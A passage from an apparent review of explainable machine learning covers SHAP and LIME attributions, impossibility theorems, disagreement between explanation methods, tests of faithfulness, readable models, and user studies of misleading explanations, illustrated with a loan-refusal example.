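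They also tested both versions on linear models, including 1,000 runs on smartphone movement data, and independent filling-in came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as an input's weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly what independent filling-in gives for a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional values can depart from that standard without testing whether the standard is right.

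Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts. They objected that independent filling-in tests a model on cases that will never occur. For example, if a lender's model uses both monthly and annual income, independent filling-in may create an applicant who earns £2,000 a month and £90,000 a year. The training data included no such person, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation. As with LIME, a dishonest lender can exploit such queries.

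Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional filling-in requires a model of how all the features relate, in addition to the model under study. Its results also depend on which features the analyst includes. If the example above had a third feature that always equalled the other two, each of the three would get one sixth, so feature 1's attribution would fall from 0.25 to 0.17 without any change in the model. Two auditors could therefore report different importance for a protected attribute because one included an extra feature.

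Lundberg and Lee, with two colleagues, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they gave one example for each side.

In the first example, they trained a linear model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one by one, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent filling-in than when they followed the one from conditional filling-in. This result was guaranteed, because for a linear model the attributions from independent filling-in measure the effect of setting a feature to its average. But it does illustrate how conditional filling-in can lead an applicant to change something that the model ignores.

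In the second example, the aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling-in ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top because it shared credit with genes the model had dropped. They note that a different kind of regression can do some of this sharing itself by spreading its weights over correlated genes.

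Later papers mostly accept that the two versions answer different questions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) holds that neither is correct in itself. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method that uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. This method matches independent filling-in when two features are related only through a common cause, and conditional filling-in when each affects the other. Conditional filling-in has also become a little more practical. Software for it exists, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds confidence intervals, which earlier software lacked, for a global version of the conditional values.

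People may not choose the version that experts would recommend. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third variant the clearest, one that draws each missing feature separately. Because it ignores even the relations among the missing features, it produces more impossible cases than ordinary independent filling-in.

For Ms Lane, whose lender's model refuses everyone from three postcodes, independent filling-in seems the better choice. It would correctly give no credit to her time in the job. Conditional filling-in would give it some credit, because short employment is common in those postcodes. An investigator looking for discrimination might still want the conditional version, because it can give credit to ethnicity if postcode stands in for it, even though the model does not use ethnicity. Chen and colleagues mention this use, and add that simpler methods, such as checking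 correlations, can also find stand-ins.

### Credit for a feature that cannot change the output

Huang and Marques-Silva have a different objection, which applies even when the two ways of filling in agree. A set of features guarantees the output if keeping those features at the case's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model of two features, where all four inputs are equally likely.

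| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is (1, 1). When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2. The average output is 0.75. Adding feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two effects cancel, so SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 and gives feature 2 the entire 0.25 difference between the output and the average.

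Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples with continuous inputs and smooth outputs, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. The arithmetic is correct, but the examples are deliberately constructed, and whether the result is an error depends on the question. If feature 1 is unknown, learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output. But someone who wants to know what would have changed this decision already knows feature 1, so for them the attributions point to the wrong feature.

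The same researchers propose keeping the Shapley formula and changing the payoffs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault entirely to the payoff function. The new payoff is 1 if a set of features guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. With this payoff, feature 1 in the example above gets a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) concludes that the payoffs this repair introduces are at least as hard to compute as the ones they replace. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from database theory, agrees that irrelevant items should get no credit. But it points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is already intractable for some very simple kinds of model, so no score that meets this requirement can be computed efficiently in general.

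For complex models, a tool called nuSHAP therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. When that sample is the training data, the check can be too easy to pass. For example, savings alone will appear to guarantee the output if no other case in the sample has exactly the applicant's savings.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top three features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers, and was below 0.45 on eight of the datasets. They concluded that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. Since the two tools measure different things, the low overlap shows that the choice of payoff matters in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is better.

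### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model would respond to a change in a feature. Liu and colleagues drew such an inference in an analysis of cancer trials that the paper cites, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

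The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP with independent filling-in has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one.

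The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Its second assumption is that, for any possible model, the class of possible models includes others that do the same thing inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight pieces of any slope. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Suppose that the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as savings increase near the applicant's current level. She may use any rule to turn the attribution into an answer, including one that involves chance. Let p be the probability that she answers correctly when the output rises, for the rising model on which her rule does worst, and let q be the same for falling models. The theorem states that

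p + q ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "savings matter here" and "savings make no difference here".

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. Suppose savings are the only feature, and both models give an applicant with 5 thousand a score of 40. Between 4 and 6 thousand, model A's score rises by 2 points per thousand, while model B's falls by 2. For simplicity, assume no baseline cases lie in this range. The slopes outside it can then be chosen so that both models' average score over the baseline cases is 30. Completeness fixes the attribution at 40 − 30 = +10 for both, so nobody can use that number to tell the models apart. With more features, the proof uses models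 that are sums of single-feature functions, and linearity keeps the other features from affecting the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that failures occur outside the worst case. They took simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a was drawn at random from a bell curve, and explained the output at x = 1. For a range of baseline data, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

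### Experiments on eight datasets

Because a theorem about all possible networks might not apply to the networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three were standard image collections. For 20 test cases per network, they computed attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then found the true answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

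SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at or near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

The first task put SHAP at a disadvantage. The researchers treated a larger positive attribution as stronger evidence that raising the feature would increase the output, but SHAP compares the case with the average. An applicant with below-average savings therefore gets a negative attribution for savings even from a linear model whose output rises with every extra pound. A user who knew the average could correct for this by dividing the attribution by the difference between the applicant's savings and the average. The experiment therefore shows that a common way of reading SHAP values fails, but it doesn't show that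 the values contain no usable information about these networks. The theorem is stronger on this point because it covers any rule the user might choose.

The version of LIME in these experiments also differed from the standard code for tabular data. It sampled points close to the case and fitted slopes without dividing the features into bands, so its good results may not carry over to the version most people use.

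The theorem concerns only the worst case over a rich class of models, so a user who knows that her model is linear can do much better than guess. Bilodeau and colleagues proved it only for independent filling-in, though they expect a similar result for the conditional version. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is neither complete nor linear, but LIME can still mislead for the reasons given in the previous section.

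The theorem also assumes that the user sees attributions for only one case. Attributions for many cases can reveal more, but the most common way of using them can mislead. Analysts often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over all their data and discard features with an average near zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model whose data lie on a ring, where feature 1 has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every real data point yet clearly affects the output. The values are zero because filling in features independently means evaluating the model at points off the ring, where its outputs can cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

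Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, which deliberately creates the impossible combinations. They prove that if a feature's SHAP values are zero on all the combinations this shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature on those combinations. They also prove that if the average is small, removing the feature would have little effect. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, however badly it approximates the exact values.

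### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then testing the model to answer it. To find out whether an applicant's savings matter, one can change her savings, rerun the model and check whether the output changes. They analyse a simple version of this test that tries random values within the range of interest and reports an effect if any value changes the output by more than a set amount. This test never reports an effect where there is none, and each additional query makes it less likely to miss a real one.

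The number of queries needed depends on how many features change together. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its inputs, and a user wants to detect a 1% change in output when features move by up to 5%. By the paper's formula, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting the effect of a single feature. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed a 90% chance.

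These figures assume a known limit on how steeply the output can change. A model with an abrupt cut-off, such as the income threshold of 50 thousand, has no such limit, and random queries could miss a narrow range of incomes where its output differs. Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant rarely has. With access, a single query can answer a specific question such as "would she have got the loan with 2 thousand more in savings?" without a surrogate.

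## Can an explanation match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons?

The rule about time in the job agreed with the lender's model on 95% of applicants but gave Ms Lane the wrong reason. Agreement on the other 5% would not have helped her, because a surrogate can match a model on every case and still use a feature that the model ignores.

### Two features that are always equal

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Its example is a model with two inputs, a permitted feature that users want the model to use and a prohibited feature that they object to. The permitted feature follows a standard bell curve centered on zero, and the prohibited feature always equals it. The model outputs 1 if the prohibited feature is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate applies the same rule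 to the permitted feature, so its outputs always match the model's even though the model uses the prohibited feature.

| Permitted feature | Prohibited feature | Model | Surrogate | Does the case occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Fidelity is an average over the cases that occur in the data, so here it is 100%. Only a case like the one in the last row could show that the surrogate is unfaithful, and the data contain no such case.

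The model would make the same decisions using the permitted feature as long as the two features stay equal. The difference matters when someone changes one feature without the other, as Ms Lane would by waiting a year and applying again, or when the lender uses the model on a new population.

Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also gave a more general condition. A misleading surrogate exists if the prohibited feature can be rebuilt from the others, as ethnicity often can from postcode and income. More precisely, the surrogate's rate of disagreement with the model is at most

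a + 2r + c

Here a is the disagreement rate of the best surrogate that may use any feature, and r is the disagreement rate of the best complex model that avoids the prohibited features. If the other features carry the same information, r is small. The last term, c, is the fidelity lost by keeping the prohibited features out of a surrogate for that second model. It should be close to zero, because the second model doesn't use them. If a is 2%, r is 3% and c is 1%, some surrogate without the prohibited features agrees with the original model on at least 91% of cases. On real bail records, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a surrogate that omitted race and gender but agreed on 98.2% of test cases with a model that used both.

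The proof applies to surrogates fitted to real cases. LIME alters copies of a case and SHAP fills in features independently. Both methods create cases like the one in the last row of the table, so both would assign importance to the prohibited feature here. But to do this they query the model on inputs that never occur, which causes the problems described in the previous two sections.

### When explainers disagree

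If several explanations fit the same model about equally well, different tools may settle on different ones. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

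- Feature agreement is the share of the top features that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement is the share that both lists put in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares two whole rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order.

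If one method ranks debts, savings and income as its top three features, in that order, and another ranks savings, debts and postcode, their feature agreement is two thirds because they share two of the three features. Their rank agreement is zero because no feature has the same position in both lists.

The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so little of the disagreement should be due to chance.

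For a neural network trained on a seven-feature version of COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, and more still on news articles. Among the top 11 words of an article, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Results on photographs were mixed. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slopes over noisy copies of the input, both scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

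Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts involving it, compared with 7.0% for the least popular method. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. A further 23% were essentially that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data, and none of these reasons is evidence about the network being explained.

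The paper reports that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them, but this figure is based on only 14 people. Two of the 14 proposed measuring fidelity or something similar. In the abstract of the journal version, Krishna and colleagues (2024) write more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them has failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because they calculate different things. For example, if an applicant has below-average savings, SHAP can give savings a negative number even if more savings would raise her score, whereas a method that reports the slope gives a positive one. Both are right, but an applicant who sees only a plus or minus sign can't tell which of the two was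 calculated.

*GRANITE* (2026) cites earlier work that traced disagreement between explanation methods mainly to how they treat features that interact and features that are correlated. It divides the cases into regions where these interactions and correlations matter less, so that the methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two surrogates fitted to the lender's past applicants could both wrongly pick time in the job.

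### Rankings that change when the model changes

Explanations can also conflict because the models differ, even when their predictions agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on each of 24 datasets. It compared the models' SHAP rankings only for cases on which all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom one tree-based model and the logistic regression both classed as high-risk, the main feature was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

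Both explanations could be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But part of the difference between the explanations may come from the tools, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression.

Even retraining the same kind of model can reorder the features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that under certain conditions no ranking of features can have three properties at once:

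- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in the model, such as a higher average size of its SHAP values.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it ranks one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. It is more specific than collinearity, or correlation between features, which is the condition given in the paper's subtitle.

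The proof is short. Suppose income and savings are such a pair. A complete ranking must put one first, say income, and a stable ranking must then do so for every model. But some model scores savings higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

Caraker and colleagues derive the Rashomon property for features that are interchangeable in the data, when training is partly random and not designed to favor either feature. The property fails if training always produces the same model. Correlation alone does not guarantee it either. If income predicts default much better than savings, income may score higher in every model. Unstable rankings seem to be common in practice. The researchers found them in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on breast-cancer data the order of correlated features flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected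 from a coin toss.

Their remedy is to average the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and accept ties, which reduces the flip rate to below 1%. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may be what a scientist wants to know. Ms Lane was refused by one particular model, so she would do better to give up stability and ask for an explanation faithful to that model. But "faithful" in this theorem means only that the ranking matches the importance scores. If the scores are misleading, as SHAP values can be, so is a ranking that matches them. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns this problem of what a user can infer from a single model's attributions.

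### How researchers test faithfulness

Several tests are meant to show whether an explanation reflects the model, and each depends on its own assumptions. The equal-features model is useful for checking these tests because we know the correct explanation. The table compares the correct explanation, which names the prohibited feature, with the false one, which names the permitted feature.

| Test | Correct explanation | False explanation |
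|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases on which a surrogate using the named feature agrees with the model | 100% | 100% |
| Share of outputs that change when the named feature takes a value from a random other case | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy lost when a new model is trained without the named feature | None | None |

The second row is a deletion test, which removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. A companion test keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays the same. The deletion test succeeds here where fidelity fails, but it assumes that the model's response to an altered input is meaningful. A photograph with a grey hole in it, or an applicant with no income on record, may change the output merely because the input is strange.

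Deletion also assumes that features contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. For example, a lender's model might approve anyone who has a guarantor or large savings. If an applicant has both, deleting either one doesn't change the decision, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would make both look irrelevant.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test by Hooker and colleagues that avoids strange inputs. The test removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random features. But the new model is not the one that needs explaining. In the equal-features example, the new model switches to the permitted feature and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. The test also takes a lot of computation, and Krishna and colleagues point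 out that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model.

Another test replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers. If an explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test and found that two popular methods for explaining image classifiers failed it. They also proposed a variant that retrains the network on shuffled labels. Both versions detect explanations that don't depend on the model, but a method can pass and still be uninformative. LIME and SHAP should pass fairly easily, since they work from the model's outputs, which change when the weights do.

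Researchers can also test explanation methods by planting a known cause in the training data. Bastings and colleagues inserted words that predicted the label into training texts. They confirmed that the trained model relied on these words, then checked whether explanation methods ranked them near the top. Ribeiro and colleagues' snow experiment worked in a similar way. This approach comes closest to testing an explanation against the truth, but it assumes that a method that can find an obvious planted cue will also find the subtler cues that models learn on their own.

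Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. A method would fail such a test if it gave different explanations for two models with matching predictions. This is a problem if the predictions are compared only on real cases. In the equal-features example, the two models' predictions match on those cases even though one model uses the prohibited feature and the other uses the permitted one, so a method that correctly told them apart would fail.

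Since the tests measure different things, their results can conflict. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked best by one measure of faithfulness was often ranked worst by another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same problem for tabular data. The survey recommends using several measures and reporting where they differ. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest identifying the tasks or kinds of input for which a method is faithful enough to be useful.

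### Plausibility against faithfulness

People asked which explanation is better will favor the more plausible one, because they can compare an explanation only with what they already believe about loans or defendants. Testing whether an explanation helps them perform a task doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a third quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

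Developers who optimise explanations for human approval may get ones that are merely persuasive. Some systems learn to write explanations from human-written examples, which encourages them to produce the reasons a person would give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since an explanation can be convincing even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

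Brevity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose ten features each lower an applicant's score by 5 points. A letter listing three of them accounts for only 15 of the 50 lost points, and the applicant may think fixing those three would be enough. MUSE, the tool that Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted for their experiments, searches for a set of if-then rules with the best weighted total of fidelity and several measures of readability, such as having few conditions. Whoever sets the weights decides how much fidelity to give up for a shorter list.

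A short explanation can be completely faithful if the model is itself simple. "Refuse the three postcodes" describes Ms Lane's lender exactly, although a loan officer might not believe it. An explanation can be both faithful and plausible when the model relies on a few things that people expect it to use. Explanation-guided learning tries to produce such models. Developers mark the evidence that a model ought to use, for example by outlining the object in each photograph, and use the markings during training.

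Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes the model or only its explanations. They pasted pictures of clothes onto unrelated backgrounds and planted a shortcut in the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of garment, or a tint over the whole picture. Networks trained in the ordinary way used the shortcuts and lost accuracy when the shortcut no longer matched the garment.

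The researchers compared two approaches. The first penalised the network when its explanation fell outside the garment. This raised the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. The second changed the training images, for example by showing the garment alone. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the garment, but improved the plausibility of its explanations less. The researchers chose the strength of each method using the same test on which they report accuracy, so these accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated.

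They also ran a deletion test, which checks whether the parts of an image that an explanation ranked highest affected the output most. Deletion scores did not reliably improve when plausibility or accuracy did. When the background shortcut was strongest, training on the garment alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, yet deletion scores fell for all six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP.

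In another case, the researchers combined both approaches to counter a strong shortcut, a coloured square. The network then relied more on the garment and its explanations moved onto it, but deletion scores fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had changed more than the network's behaviour. Before the correction, explanations that pointed to the square were implausible but faithful, because the network was using it.

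The two goals sometimes improved together. Penalising explanations that fell outside the garment raised deletion scores in some settings, mainly for gradient-based explanations, the kind used in training. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite work on cracks in materials that took its target explanations from the physics of stress around the crack. Such guidance can help because it reflects what determines the answer. The images in Dembinsky and colleagues' own experiments were artificial, and natural shortcuts may be harder to separate from the object, as the tint already was in those images.

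### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many of these problems are avoidable. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and readers cannot tell where. For decisions about loans, bail or medical treatment, she would use a model that people can read, which serves as its own explanation. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features.

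Lakkaraju and Bastani, like Krishna and colleagues, say that complex models often perform better. The accuracies are more mixed in two of the studies above, both of which used logistic regression as the simple model.

| Data | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 datasets (Thackshanaramana B) | 79.2% | 81.8% to 82.7% |
| COMPAS (Krishna and colleagues) | 84% | 82% to 84% |
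| German Credit (Krishna and colleagues) | 74% | 69% to 75% |

On the 24 datasets, logistic regression would make 26 to 35 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. It did about as well as the complex models on COMPAS and German Credit, which involve decisions like those Rudin had in mind. But the German Credit test set had only 200 applicants, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance, and the COMPAS models predicted the commercial tool's risk score instead of whether defendants reoffended. None of these comparisons used the best possible models of each kind. Thackshanaramana B left all the models at their default settings, and one of the datasets had 856 features, too many for anyone to read even as a weighted sum.

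A lender could also use a surrogate tree to make its decisions instead of to explain them. The tree would then explain every decision exactly, though the decisions might be less accurate. In Craven and Shavlik's 1996 experiments, the TREPAN trees were 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks they imitated.

The argument is weaker for text and images. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that nobody knows how to build readable equivalents of many modern models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a model's readability is only a claim until someone tests it. For example, many researchers regarded attention, the weights some language models give to different words, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether it showed what drove the output.

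Correlated features cause difficulties for readable models too. Caraker and colleagues point out that when Lasso keeps one feature from a correlated group, chance may decide which one. The weighted sum shows exactly what the model uses, but not what the chosen feature stands in for. If Ms Lane's lender had published the rule "refuse these three postcodes", she would have known the real reason for her refusal, but the approval rates of the two ethnic groups would still have differed by 50 percentage points.

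## Do readers notice when an explanation is wrong?

Ms Lane could not check the lender's explanation because she had no access to the model. Researchers have tested whether people with more training do better. Their experiments measure whether people like or trust an explanation, whether it helps them predict what the model will do, and whether it improves their decisions. An explanation can succeed on one of these measures and fail on the others.

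### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a surrogate can match a model perfectly and still identify the wrong feature. They also tested misleading explanations on people, using records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record has 37 features and a label, which is "risky" if the defendant fled or committed a new crime.

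The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which features a model should and should not use. The top features to leave out were race and gender, and the top features to include were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It was right on 83.3% of test cases. They made it a readable list of if-then rules so that they could show some students the model itself and find out whether those students would trust it.

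They then used a modified version of MUSE to fit three sets of rules to the model's outputs. In the main comparison, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of these explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
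| Explanation with race, gender and the two expected features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two expected features only | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot account for the differences in trust. The students mostly justified their answers by whether they had seen race and gender in the rules. This was a sensible check, but students who saw the rules without race and gender could not tell from them that the model used both. Most of these students trusted the model, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

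The groups were small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give their sizes, but 41 students in four groups is about ten each, and 9.1% and 70% fit 1 of 11 students and 7 of 10. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap that large between them less than 1% of the time. The gap between 70% and 88% is one or two students and could easily be chance. The question also described the explanation as the work of "state-of-the-art ML", which may have encouraged trust. Because the researchers designed these explanations to mislead, the experiment does not show how often LIME or SHAP mislead people by accident.

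The other six students could explore the model through MUSE, which lets users check, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and such a tool helps most when users already suspect what to look for.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Even data scientists, who build models for a living, misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with an altered version of the Adult Income data. Five used SHAP to explain a gradient-boosting model, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up one curve per feature.

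The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at 38. The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 problems, and only four questioned the jump. Yet the group rated its understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

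The charts in that exercise were accurate, and the participants explained away what they saw. Kaur and colleagues then tested wrong explanations in a follow-up survey of 197 people. They showed about half of the participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident as other participants that the explanations were reasonable, and about as ready to deploy the model. They had noticed that something was wrong, but seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the chart. Few people in any group expressed suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for deployment.

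When asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction meant, 5.6% of respondents described it accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand it at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, although the two groups saw different models. But GAM users were no less willing to deploy a model trained on faulty data, so an accurate account of a model does not ensure that people will examine it critically. People with more experience of machine learning gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. Everyone in the survey saw fixed charts, and some might have found more if they had been able to explore the data.

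### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

Ratings of trust and confidence measure what people think of an explanation, but researchers can test what people have learned from it by asking them to predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this test with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks, one trained on the Adult Income data and the other on film reviews.

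In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the other test, they saw a case with the network's output and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the network was wrong on half of them, which meant that students could not succeed by simply giving the right answer.

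Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output 70.7% of the time for income and 62.7% for film reviews. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed their accuracy, in percentage points, and how students rated it out of 7 for showing the reasons behind the output.

| Explanation | Income: change | Income: rating | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
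| LIME | +11.3 | 5.4 | +1.0 | 4.8 |
| Conditions that keep the output the same | +5.0 | 5.0 | +1.7 | 3.9 |
| Steps that would flip the output | +5.3 | 4.6 | −1.9 | 3.9 |
| A similar past case | +1.7 | 4.2 | +3.7 | 4.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | 5.1 | +3.8 | 4.5 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant, and its margin of error was nearly 9 points either way. With ten comparisons in the table, a result this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight even if no method worked. Similar past cases also helped by 9.5 points in the test with altered versions.

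The ratings predicted these gains poorly. LIME had the highest rating for film reviews, where it made almost no difference. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating for income but the smallest gain. Hase and Bansal also compared ratings with individual predictions and found no evidence that students predicted more accurately after seeing explanations they had rated highly. The data do not rule out a modest link. On film reviews, a rating one point higher could go with accuracy anywhere from 2.9 percentage points lower to 5.2 higher.

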